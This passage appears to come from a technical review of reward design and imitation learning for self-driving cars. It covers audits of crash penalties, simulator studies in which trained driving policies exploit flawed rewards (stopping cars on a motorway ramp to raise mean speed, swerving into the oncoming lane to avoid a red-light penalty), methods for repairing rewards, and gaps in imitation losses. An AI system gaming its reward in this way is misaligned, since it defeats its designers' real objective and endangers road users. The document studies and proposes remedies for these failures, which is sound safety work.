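Designing a reward by trial and error catches blatant faults, which may be why the audit found no catastrophic loopholes of the sort that trained policies have exploited in simulators. But it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. A crash penalty of 10 may look adequate because the algorithm in use learns to avoid crashes anyway, but a stronger algorithm or a longer run could reveal that the penalty is too low. Tuning the reward with one algorithm also gives that algorithm an unfair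 advantage in comparisons with others. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what the task requires.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in the scenarios the designer had in mind. Its planner avoids risk in unfamiliar scenarios. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead searches for scenarios that would expose a bad reward while the designer can still revise it. In experiments with a simulated designer, this method recovered better rewards than choosing scenarios at random or by apparent difficulty. A designer looking for hard cases would probably have skipped one of the useful scenarios, a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward under test led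 to a crash.

Language models can now automate part of reward design. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model generated 200 reward functions for a racing game. The paper lists staying near the centre of the track among the most common terms. The same kind of shaping had kept the car of Jaritz and colleagues off the best racing line.

### Rewards since the audit

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on reward functions published in 2025 and 2026. The closest work is *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which catalogues the reward terms in papers that use CARLA. The catalogue shows which terms are popular, but one would still have to add them up over a drive to see whether a formula gives a higher total to a drive that ends in a crash than to one that doesn't.

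Recent papers give a few examples, though too few to estimate how common the faults are now. Reward shaping is still in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards speed and penalises distance from the lane centre. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two policies, one trained on a reward that covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, and the other on a reward that adds terms for speed, comfort and lane position.

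Low crash penalties also persist in recent work. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0, then counting only these end values, a car that hits five pedestrians or cyclists for every three successful trips scores the same as a parked one. However, the method is meant to control rare risks and may restrain the car by means other than the reward.

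*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second stretches, and a collision anywhere in a stretch replaces all of that stretch's reward with −5. Unlike under the CARLA reward, the car can't offset a crash with progress made earlier in the same stretch. It keeps the reward from earlier stretches, however, so a long drive that ends in a crash could outscore staying parked.

### Checking a reward by machine

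The eight checks take time and judgement to carry out by hand. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive way to validate a driving reward, and no automatic one. They considered some of the checks impractical for a task as complex as driving, especially the search for behaviour that a reward encourages by accident. They suggested starting from software that generates dangerous traffic scenarios.

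Gu (2024) took a more formal approach in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*. A model checker is a program that explores every state a mathematical model can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule. Gu wrote the reward as an automaton, a few states with rules for moving between them. In the normal state, separate totals for safety, progress and comfort rise at the same steady rate. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton enters a state in which the safety total falls and the other two stop growing. A third state reduces the progress total when the car moves away from its goal, and a fourth reduces the comfort total when the car accelerates or turns too sharply.

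Engineers can then put queries to the model checker. One of them amounts to

$$\text{in every reachable state:}\quad \text{too close} \;\Rightarrow\; w_1 S + w_2 C + w_3 P \le 0$$

where $S$, $C$ and $P$ are the totals for safety, comfort and progress, and the $w$'s are their weights. The query asks whether a car that is dangerously close to something can ever have a positive score. Suppose the weights are all 1 and the car has driven normally for 60 time units, so each total is 60. When it gets too close to a lorry, its score is 180 and the query fails. The safety total would have to fall from 60 to −120 before the car had used up its credit. If it falls as fast as it rose, the car could follow the lorry too closely for 180 time units first.

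Gu used queries like this to choose the weights for an ordinary reward formula. The queries exposed weights that let accumulated rewards for progress outweigh the penalty for unsafe situations, and they took less than 20 seconds to run on a laptop.

The automaton can have specification gaps of its own. On a collision, Gu's example divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. This is a severe penalty if the total is positive, but it would turn a total of −120 into −1.2, so the crash would improve the score. (The example can do without this rule if a separate safety controller prevents all collisions in the model.)

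A model checker's result also holds only for the model. When Gu deliberately made the simulated sensors coarse and slow, a controller that the tool had synthesised to be safe still let the car come closer to an obstacle than the safe distance. The experiments covered a single left turn at one junction. In an earlier version of the tool, synthesis time for such a controller grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

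### From the formula to the car's behaviour

A car trained with a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked won't necessarily crash. All nine rewards in the audit gave the highest return to a safe arrival, so a policy that could always arrive safely would only lower its return by crashing. The fault matters when the car has to weigh progress against risk, for example in fog or when joining fast traffic. How often that happens and what the car then does depend on the roads and the training as well as the reward formula. A car trained with a reward that passes every check may still fail to generalise.

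Readers can rarely tell from the published results whether a policy drives badly because of a bad reward or poor learning. Of the eight closely studied papers that used reward shaping, only three reported the return their policies earned. If a trained car in one of the other five collided often, the reward may have encouraged collisions, or the algorithm may have failed to maximise the reward. To look for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return from the drive in which the car misbehaved with the return from a version changed just enough to remove the misbehaviour, as in the red-light case.

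## Simulator experiments with drivers trained by reward

In a simulator, researchers can score a policy on both its training reward and the true objective, so they can tell a bad reward from poor learning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with cars joining a motorway from a ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving that speeds a car up on a clear road and slows it down behind another car. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the rest. It observes their positions and speeds, and those of the cars directly ahead and behind.

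The true objective was to keep commute times short and acceleration gentle, but the proxy replaced commute time with the mean speed of all the cars. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while those with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

### Why stopping on the ramp scores well

Suppose there are ten cars, and the policy controls two of them, both on the ramp. If they merge, all ten cars drive at 22 metres per second and the mean speed is 22. If they stop, the other eight can drive at 30:

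$$\frac{8\times 30+2\times 0}{10}=24$$

When two cars stop on the ramp instead of merging, the mean speed rises by 2 metres per second, but the average commute gets longer. Over a 2 km stretch, every car takes 91 seconds if the two cars merge. If they stop, the other eight take 67 seconds each, and the two are still on the ramp when the simulation ends. Even if it ends after five minutes and those two count as 300 seconds each, the average is 113 seconds.

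A stopped car adds zero to the total speed however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. The proxy therefore limits how much reward the policy can lose by leaving a car stopped. Stopping gives a higher mean speed than merging only when few cars are on the ramp. If five of the ten cars were there, the other five would have to drive at 44 metres per second to match the mean speed from merging.

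### Larger networks and sudden changes

Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In the merging task, the policies switched abruptly from merging to blocking the ramp above a certain network size. An engineer extrapolating from tests of small networks would have had little warning of this switch.

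The study covered nine flawed proxies, four for traffic and the rest for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly. Three of those four were traffic proxies: one used mean speed, one measured speed only near the merge, and one penalized lane changes too little. The remaining traffic proxy penalized acceleration too little but caused no such drop. Its weights were also wrong, so it counts as hackable under the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, but training did not produce a policy that exploited it harmfully.

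More precise control had a similar effect to a larger network. When the researchers rounded the policy's accelerations more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. They tested longer training only in the Atari game, in which a plane flies along a river. The proxy there set too small a penalty for jerky movement, and the true reward rose and then fell during training, as in the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues.

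Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy that people had checked. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For the mean-speed proxy, where seven of the 23 policies were bad, the three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent. Someone watching a replay would probably have noticed the cars stopped on the ramp.

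### A reward for driving in Tartu

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed proxies, whereas Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to write a good reward because they hope to put a policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the moving vehicles and learn by driving among one another. They based their approach on Gigaflow, a training system developed at Apple that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025).

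The Tartu map has 436 km of lanes, including junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each training run lasts 20 to 40 seconds and places 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across, along with parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The policy acts ten times a second and collects these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road at $v$ metres per second | down to $-(1+0.1v)$ |
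| Touching the stop line of a red light | down to −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | down to −0.01 per step |
| Position in the lane | about +0.0002 per step at the centre, −0.0024 a metre away |
| Direction of travel | about +0.00006 per step along the lane, −0.025 against it |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 metres per second or more | +0.00025 per step |

For most of these terms, each simulated driver gets its own random weight, and the policy receives the weights as input. The table shows the strictest penalties and largest rewards, which the team used in its tests.

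The list has no penalty for driving over the line at a stop sign. The Tartu map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and give-way signs, and give-way signs are much more common there. Sisask and colleagues therefore wanted a car to stop at such a line only when it had to let another vehicle pass.

### What 110 red-light violations had in common

The team tested its policies in CARLA, which has its own checks for traffic violations. Their better policy, a type of network called a Transformer, had a red-light violation rate of 2.20 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues then watched recordings of 110 of these violations.

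In about 84 per cent of these cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator penalises a car only if its outline touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also records a violation if the car has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction. A car that crosses the line on green but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red therefore breaks CARLA's rule without losing any reward in training. The team calls this explanation a hypothesis. Retraining with CARLA's definition and counting the violations again would test it.

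In the other 16 per cent, about 18 cases, the policy drove around the stop line. In the Tartu simulator the line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can move into the oncoming lane, pass the light and avoid the penalty. Driving around the line is much more dangerous than a disagreement about where a junction begins.

A rough calculation shows how the detour could score higher than waiting. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so a waiting car gives up about 0.05 points a second. The penalty for crossing the red line is 1 point, as much as a car gives up in 20 seconds of waiting. A light stays red for at most 10 seconds in training, so stopping scores higher than crossing the line. If the simulator compares a car in the oncoming lane with that lane's direction, the car loses 0.25 points a second there. A one-second detour then loses as many points as a five-second wait,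 so it scores higher than waiting if the light will stay red for more than five seconds. This calculation leaves out discounting and the risk of a head-on collision.

### Stopping and giving way

The team also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, no other vehicle was at the junction or the car had no need to give way to one. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, about 16 cases, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Only these last cases clearly went against the team's intention. Most of the others broke a rule that the team had deliberately left out of the reward.

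But the policy had not learned what the lines mean. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which one vehicle approached on a main road and another on a side road with a line across it. None ended in a collision, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them. When the team hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars seem to have settled which would go first by reacting to each other, without using the line, which is easier when both run the same policy. In CARLA, where other software drives the traffic, two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop.

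The reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians either. In 64 staged scenes with someone waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39 per cent. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed in front of them in 15 per cent and passed behind them in 71 per cent. The team counts passing behind the pedestrian as yielding, which is debatable.

Sisask and colleagues propose penalising a car for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane it uses, and for passing a waiting pedestrian. Giving way is harder to specify. They have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a line, so they suggest adding examples of human driving.

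### Why did Gigaflow stop at red lights?

Gigaflow also rewards progress towards a goal and keeping to the lane, and penalises collisions, red-light violations and harsh acceleration. Yet it rarely ran red lights in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues find this puzzling because, as far as they know, Gigaflow modelled the lights and the penalty in a very similar way. They are also unsure how it treated stop signs, since they found conflicting statements in the Gigaflow paper, whose main text lists a penalty for running them.

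Gigaflow's network also had about 6 million parameters, roughly ten times as many as the Tartu policies. It trained on 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 57 for the Tartu Transformer. Its training maps included altered versions of CARLA's maps. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A small difference in how the two simulators draw a stop line could also matter.

If size or training explains the difference, its effect here is the opposite of that in the merge, where larger networks exploited the reward more. The two results could still be consistent, because a policy that is better at maximising the proxy would choose whichever manoeuvre scores higher. In the merge, blocking the ramp gave a higher mean speed than merging. At a red light, waiting may earn more reward than the detour once the policy accounts for oncoming traffic, so a better-trained policy would wait. Comparing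 the returns from waiting and from the detour in the Tartu simulator, as in the earlier robotaxi example, would help to test this explanation.

### Giving the policy varied reward weights

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every simulated driver different reward weights and told the policy the weights of the car it was driving, but not of the others. Some drivers were penalised little for running red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. The policy therefore had to learn to handle unpredictable drivers nearby, and engineers could choose a cautious style afterwards without retraining.

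In the Tartu study, drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a driver. For hitting the edge of the road, the weight made a difference only up to about 0.25.

Varying the weights did not close the gap at the red light. The red-light penalty is zero when the car goes around the line, whatever the weight, so the policy could still avoid it at the strictest setting. The designer also still faces a difficult choice, because, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out, the designer must choose the range from which to draw the weights instead of the weights themselves. In that paper's experiments without varied weights, policies collided more among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model than among copies of themselves, and the difference was greater with a more heavily shaped reward.

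Cusumano-Towner and colleagues credit much of their result to the scale of training and call their reward minimalistic. *Pictura* (2026), which presents a later simulator in the same style, instead lists carefully shaped rewards among the requirements for this kind of training.

### Penalties that stop the car

The collision-only rewards mentioned earlier cause the opposite failure. In the CARLA tests that *DriveMind* reports, the two policies trained on them averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered about 5 and 15 metres per drive, and never reached their destination. Moving could only lose them points, whereas the cars on the motorway ramp stopped because this raised the speed of everyone else.

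### Staying close to ordinary driving

Human drivers almost never block a ramp, so a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour should discourage it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the same merge, using a base policy that imitated the Intelligent Driver Model. They applied the penalty to the occupancy measure by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's driving from the base policy's, and subtracting reward wherever the network easily recognised the new driving.

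They ran each method five times and reported the median true reward, shown here in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on mean speed alone | −57.38 |
| Mean speed, with the best penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Mean speed, with the best penalty on occupancy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy alone gave a result about 25 times worse than the base policy's, while training on the true reward in the same simulator more than halved the base policy's loss. This is strong evidence that the proxy caused the failure, since the simulator and the learning method could produce good driving. The best occupancy penalty achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement available from the true reward, and the best action penalty about 73 per cent.

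The results for the penalties are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward, which an engineer could not measure in practice. One version of the occupancy penalty had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6 across its five runs, so a single training run could have gone very badly.

In the merge, how good a proxy looks also depends heavily on the driving used to judge it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that mean speed and the true reward were positively correlated under the human-like base policy, while Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation across drives by policies they had trained.

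Researchers have also used recorded human driving to make policies trained by self-play drive more like people. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards a policy for behaving like a model of human drivers, because policies that only maximise reward may act unpredictably around people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9 per cent of tests when trained without human data, 16.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it and 21.8 per cent with three hours. Training on 1,000 maps without human data reduced the figure to 5.8 per cent. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that the imitation losses used in such methods limit how far self-play can explore beyond the recorded behaviour.

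### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A penalty for unfamiliar driving leaves the faulty reward in place. Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from October 2025 that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces, changes the reward itself. It needs a proxy and a reference policy, which does not have to drive especially well. In the merge, it works as follows:

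1. Train a policy on the current reward, which is the original proxy in the first round.
2. Record 19 drives by this policy and 19 by the reference policy.
3. Pair every drive by one policy with every drive by the other, and ask which drive in each pair is better. This takes 19 × 19 = 361 comparisons.
4. Train a network $g$ to correct the proxy so that it agrees with all the answers collected so far.
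5. Add $g$ to the original proxy and begin the next round.

Many corrections could satisfy the same answers. The method chooses among them by minimising

$$L(g)=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy right}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a drive, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ is large when the corrected reward disagrees with the answers. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changes to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the $\lambda_2$ term discourages changes to the better drive, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the worse one.

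In the ten-car example, blocking the ramp scores 24 and merging scores 22, but the answer given was that merging is better. The correction could add more than 2 points to the merging drive or subtract more than 2 from the blocking drive. Adding points would also reward any mistakes the reference policy made while merging, so the method is biased towards subtracting. When the researchers removed the two extra terms, training became less stable and the true reward fell.

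After two rounds in the merge, or 722 comparisons, the method performed about as well as learning an entire reward from comparisons without a proxy. In the other three test environments, it was clearly better at that stage. Its main advantage in traffic was stability, since the alternatives sometimes got worse as they collected more comparisons. It also outperformed the reference policy, and training for longer on the repaired traffic reward did no harm.

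The researchers generated the answers to these comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking people, because collecting so many expert judgements would have cost too much. At one minute each, 361 comparisons would take a person about six hours per round. People may also disagree about which drive is better or overlook a brief danger in a long recording. Once the policy drives better than the reference policy, the comparisons may stop revealing its remaining faults. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives a small example in which the repair ends with a policy that beats the reference but is not the best available.

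The evidence that these repairs work in traffic is also narrow. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tests another method, again on a version of this merge. Success on the merge does not show that a repair would have detected the detour around Tartu's stop lines.

### Failure rates in simulation and on the road

Simulators are much less useful for estimating how often a policy would fail on real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow in Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic, and counted 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They inspected each collision and found that in 55.6 per cent, a simulated car made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the policy's car. In another 41.7 per cent, vehicles or pedestrians already overlapped when the scenario began. They judged only five collisions to be avoidable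 and the policy's fault, so the raw count was 37 times the number of avoidable failures.

A simulator can also make a policy look better than it is. In Sisask and colleagues' early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible on a real road, until the team added a limit on tyre friction. Pan and colleagues trained policies to survive in the Atari game without shooting, and some of these exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

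Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, but the other drivers were copies of the same policy. The Tartu policies received accurate positions for nearby vehicles, including any that a wall would hide from a real car's sensors.

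## Experiments with drivers trained to imitate people

Engineers who train a policy to copy human drivers don't have to write a reward, so they avoid the faulty formulas behind the blocked ramp and the detour in Tartu. The imitation loss has omissions of its own, however. Many current planners output a whole trajectory, and Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, give a typical loss for training them:

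$$L=\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{t=1}^{N_f}\lVert \hat v_t-v_t\rVert_1$$

$v_t$ is the human driver's position at future moment $t$, $\hat v_t$ is the car's planned position at that moment, and $N_f$ is the number of future moments. Like the earlier loss for single actions, this loss does not depend on whether an error causes a crash.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps into the lane 21 metres ahead. The human driver brakes steadily and stops after 20 metres. One plan brakes slightly less than the human did, and another brakes much harder.

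| | Metres covered after 1, 2, 3 and 4 s | Average error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 8.75, 15, 18.75, 20 | – | stops 1 m short |
| Gentler braking | 8.88, 15.5, 19.88, 22 | 0.94 m | hits the pedestrian at 8 km/h |
| Harder braking | 8, 12, 12.5, 12.5 | 4.38 m | stops 8.5 m short |

The loss favours the plan that hits the pedestrian, because its average error is less than a quarter of the other's.

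Rare hazards also have little influence on average error. If one recorded moment in 10,000 calls for emergency braking, and a policy misses the human's position by 10 metres every time, those misses add 1 millimetre to its average error. Following ordinary drives 1 millimetre more closely would offset them.

### Small errors that build up

The loss also covers only situations that human drivers got into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on what can happen elsewhere. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a situation the expert reached. Over $T$ steps, each costing at most 1, the total cost $J$ satisfies

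$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{expert}})+T^2\varepsilon$$

The policy could make its first mistake at any of the $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each. That mistake may put it in a situation that no recording covers, and it may then get all the remaining steps wrong, which could be nearly $T$ more. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes were isolated, while the bound allows 10.

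Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the cost does grow with $T^2$. Errors in driving often compound less, because a car that drifts a little can usually steer back. But a policy can steer back only if it has learned how, and careful human drivers provide few examples of recovery.

### Copying the car's own motion

Drivers seldom change speed much from one moment to the next, so a policy can predict most recorded actions by repeating the previous one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. The shortcut works on recordings because the previous action was a human's response to the road, but when the policy is driving, it repeats its own previous action and may fail to respond to changes on the road.

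The copycat problem is a form of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on. The paper also reprints results from an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted unseen demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the clearer result.

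Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related fault in policies trained to copy an automated driver with perfect information in the CARLA simulator. A stopped car in the recordings almost always stayed stopped in the next moment, so the policies associated low speed with not accelerating. Some stopped and never set off again, which the researchers called the inertia problem. It caused a larger share of failures as they added training data, and 10 hours of driving gave better results than 100 in most conditions. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image raised the success rate in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town from 13 to 24 per cent, but some cars still got stuck.

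Tests on recorded drives can reward the same shortcut. Zhai and colleagues built a small planner, which they called an "impractical toy", that received only the car's recent motion and a command to turn or go straight. On nuScenes, a set of drives recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore, its average error was 0.29 metres. Two planners that used cameras, VAD and UniAD, had average errors of 0.37 and 1.03 metres.

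Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past positions, which could leak the human driver's intentions, from the inputs of a planner without cameras and still got an error of 0.35 metres. They calculated that 73.9 per cent of the data showed driving straight ahead. Blanking VAD's cameras barely changed its plans, but changing the speed it received altered them greatly. A different test showed a weakness in the planner without cameras, which crossed the edge of the road in 2.93 per cent of its plans, compared with 1.59 per cent for a version of UniAD that also received the car's motion.

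### Adding a hazard and changing nothing else

A planner might fail to respond to an obstacle because it didn't detect the obstacle, or because the detection had too little effect on the plan. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these causes in Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model receives camera video and the car's recent motion, writes out a chain of reasoning, and then generates a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

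The researchers built pairs of scenes in CARLA with the same location, camera views and recent motion. One scene in each pair had a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, and the other had a clear road. They sampled six trajectories per scene and counted how many passed through the space the obstacle occupied. The share was 58.1 per cent at the first six sites and 65.0 per cent at six new sites.

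These tests were open-loop, so the team also let the model replan as it drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real recorded scenes. In 24 scenes, they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead. Front collisions rose from about 25 to 79 per cent of runs, although gentle braking would still have been enough at the relevant moments. In a stricter version, they added no car but made one already in the recording stop at a place it had actually occupied. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake, it typically slowed by about 2 metres per second but hit the stopped car in 13. It had no collisions with the other car when that car kept moving.

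The network's visual features contained information about the hazard. Using those features, a simple linear classifier could distinguish scenes with an obstacle from clear ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 where guessing would score 0.5. This doesn't show that the planner used the information. The written reasoning had little effect on the plan. When the researchers turned a stopped car 8 metres away from lengthwise to broadside, the share of reasoning texts that included a call to stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, yet the planned distance grew by 0.41 metres.

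To find out whether the model could generate a safe stop at all, Cercola and colleagues left its parameters alone and adjusted each trajectory $x$ as the model generated it:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta t\,v_\theta(x_k)-\eta_k\nabla E(x_k)$$

The network's own update is $v_\theta$. The penalty $E$ grows mainly as the plan goes further past a safe stopping point, and the last term moves the plan in the direction that reduces $E$, with strength $\eta_k$. The researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position.

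| Test | Measure | Obstacle, no penalty | Obstacle, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, first six sites | plans entering the obstacle | 58.1% | 14.5% |
| CARLA, six new sites | plans entering the obstacle | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| AlpaSim, braking needed | runs hitting the stopped car | 54% | 0% |

At the first six sites, all the remaining failures came from obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. About a quarter of the original 58.1 per cent was therefore probably unavoidable. The penalty also made the car overcautious. In AlpaSim, its median closest distance to the stopped car was 18 metres.

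When the researchers estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own visual features, the planned paths entered the obstacle in 11.7 per cent of cases at the new sites. The estimator they had fitted in CARLA did not work on AlpaSim's images, and even after they refitted it, it had trouble telling a stopped car ahead from a moving one.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. In 273 recorded situations with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and no braking was necessary, so a careful driver might produce a similar pattern. Removing the car's motion history shifted the plan forwards or backwards about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. But a planner without speed information will misjudge distances on any road, whereas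 camera images affect how fast it should go mostly when there is something ahead to react to.

Other models failed in similar ways. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12 per cent of cases, whether or not there was a hazard. VaVAM, which does not receive the car's speed, entered obstacles less often in open-loop tests, but when driving it collided as often as Alpamayo and left the road in most runs. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its learned planner. Nine of 16 textbook planners drove better, and the best scored 41.8 out of 100 against the learned planner's 32.0, so UniAD's detections were good enough for better driving than its learned planner achieved.

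### Why recorded drives hid the failure

People rarely drive fast towards a stationary obstacle in their lane, and Cercola and colleagues found only a few such moments in nuScenes. In their 273 recorded situations, only 2.5 per cent of Alpamayo's plans entered an obstacle.

The motion recorded before the moment under test can also reveal the correct response. A driver who sees a hazard early has usually begun to slow down by then, so a plan that continues the slowing will match the recording even if the obstacle has no influence on the plan.

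*BADAS-3.0* (2026) applies a similar paired test to real video. For each incident, the researchers cut an earlier stretch from the same clip, ending before the hazard became visible. Using real video removes the doubt about artificial images, but the car's speed and surroundings may differ between the two stretches, along with the hazard.

### A gap in the objective or a failure to generalise?

By the test used for the red-light violation, a policy has failed to generalise if its objective rates the right behaviour as better than what the policy did. Where a human stopped for an obstacle, a plan that stops in the same place has a lower loss than one that drives on. Failing to brake there is therefore a failure to generalise, and more examples should help.

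In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained imitation policies on recordings of human driving in San Francisco. The policy trained on all the recordings collided or left the road in 9.74 per cent of the most dangerous 1 per cent of test scenarios. A policy trained with the same loss on only the most dangerous tenth of the recordings did so in 5.79 per cent.

The argument for a gap in the objective is that the loss is an average over the recordings, so choosing different recordings changes which behaviour minimises it. With the usual mixture of recordings, ignoring hazards barely raises the loss. The loss is also almost the same for a safe stop and one that is slightly too late. Most of Alpamayo's plans for obstacles 8 metres away braked almost to a stop but still entered the obstacle, much like the gentler plan in the pedestrian example.

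Alpamayo is an imperfect test of imitation because NVIDIA also trained it by reinforcement learning (*Alpamayo-1.5-10B* model card, 2026). *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on its predecessor, calls imitation "only a proxy" for what the expert wanted, and describes rewards for good reasoning, for actions that match the reasoning, and for trajectory quality. Cercola and colleagues did not retrain the model, so they can't say which stage of training caused the failure. Retraining it with the same losses and rewards, plus many recordings of people braking for stationary obstacles, would help settle the question. On present evidence, both explanations probably apply: the model failed to generalise, and correcting the failure would have reduced the average loss only slightly.

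### Letting the policy drive during training

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger to stop errors from building up. The policy drives, an expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches, and engineers add the expert's actions to the training data and retrain the policy. After enough rounds, the extra error can grow in proportion to the number of steps $T$ instead of $T^2$, if the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake.

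DAgger needs an expert for dangerous situations, where engineers can't safely put a human driver. Engineers can use software as the teacher in a simulator, but somebody has to write its rules. *Lao Siji* (2026) used closed-loop training to adapt openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Over three training runs, the final policy was still at fault in 44 front collisions. The researchers knew the human driver's timing for 35 of these. In 31 of those 35, the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of 2 seconds. The researchers suspect that the teacher's rule for setting the pace contributed, but they did not test it separately.

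Learning from reward does not require a teacher's answers, but *OPTED* (2026) notes that it typically takes orders of magnitude more interaction with the simulator.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Lu and colleagues trained a policy to maximise a sum of reward and imitation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

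The second term is large when the policy gives a high probability to what the human did, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In familiar traffic both terms guide the policy, and in situations without recordings the reward takes over. The reward had only two parts:

$$R=\min(d_{\text{vehicle}}-1,\,0)+\operatorname{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\,-2,\,0)$$

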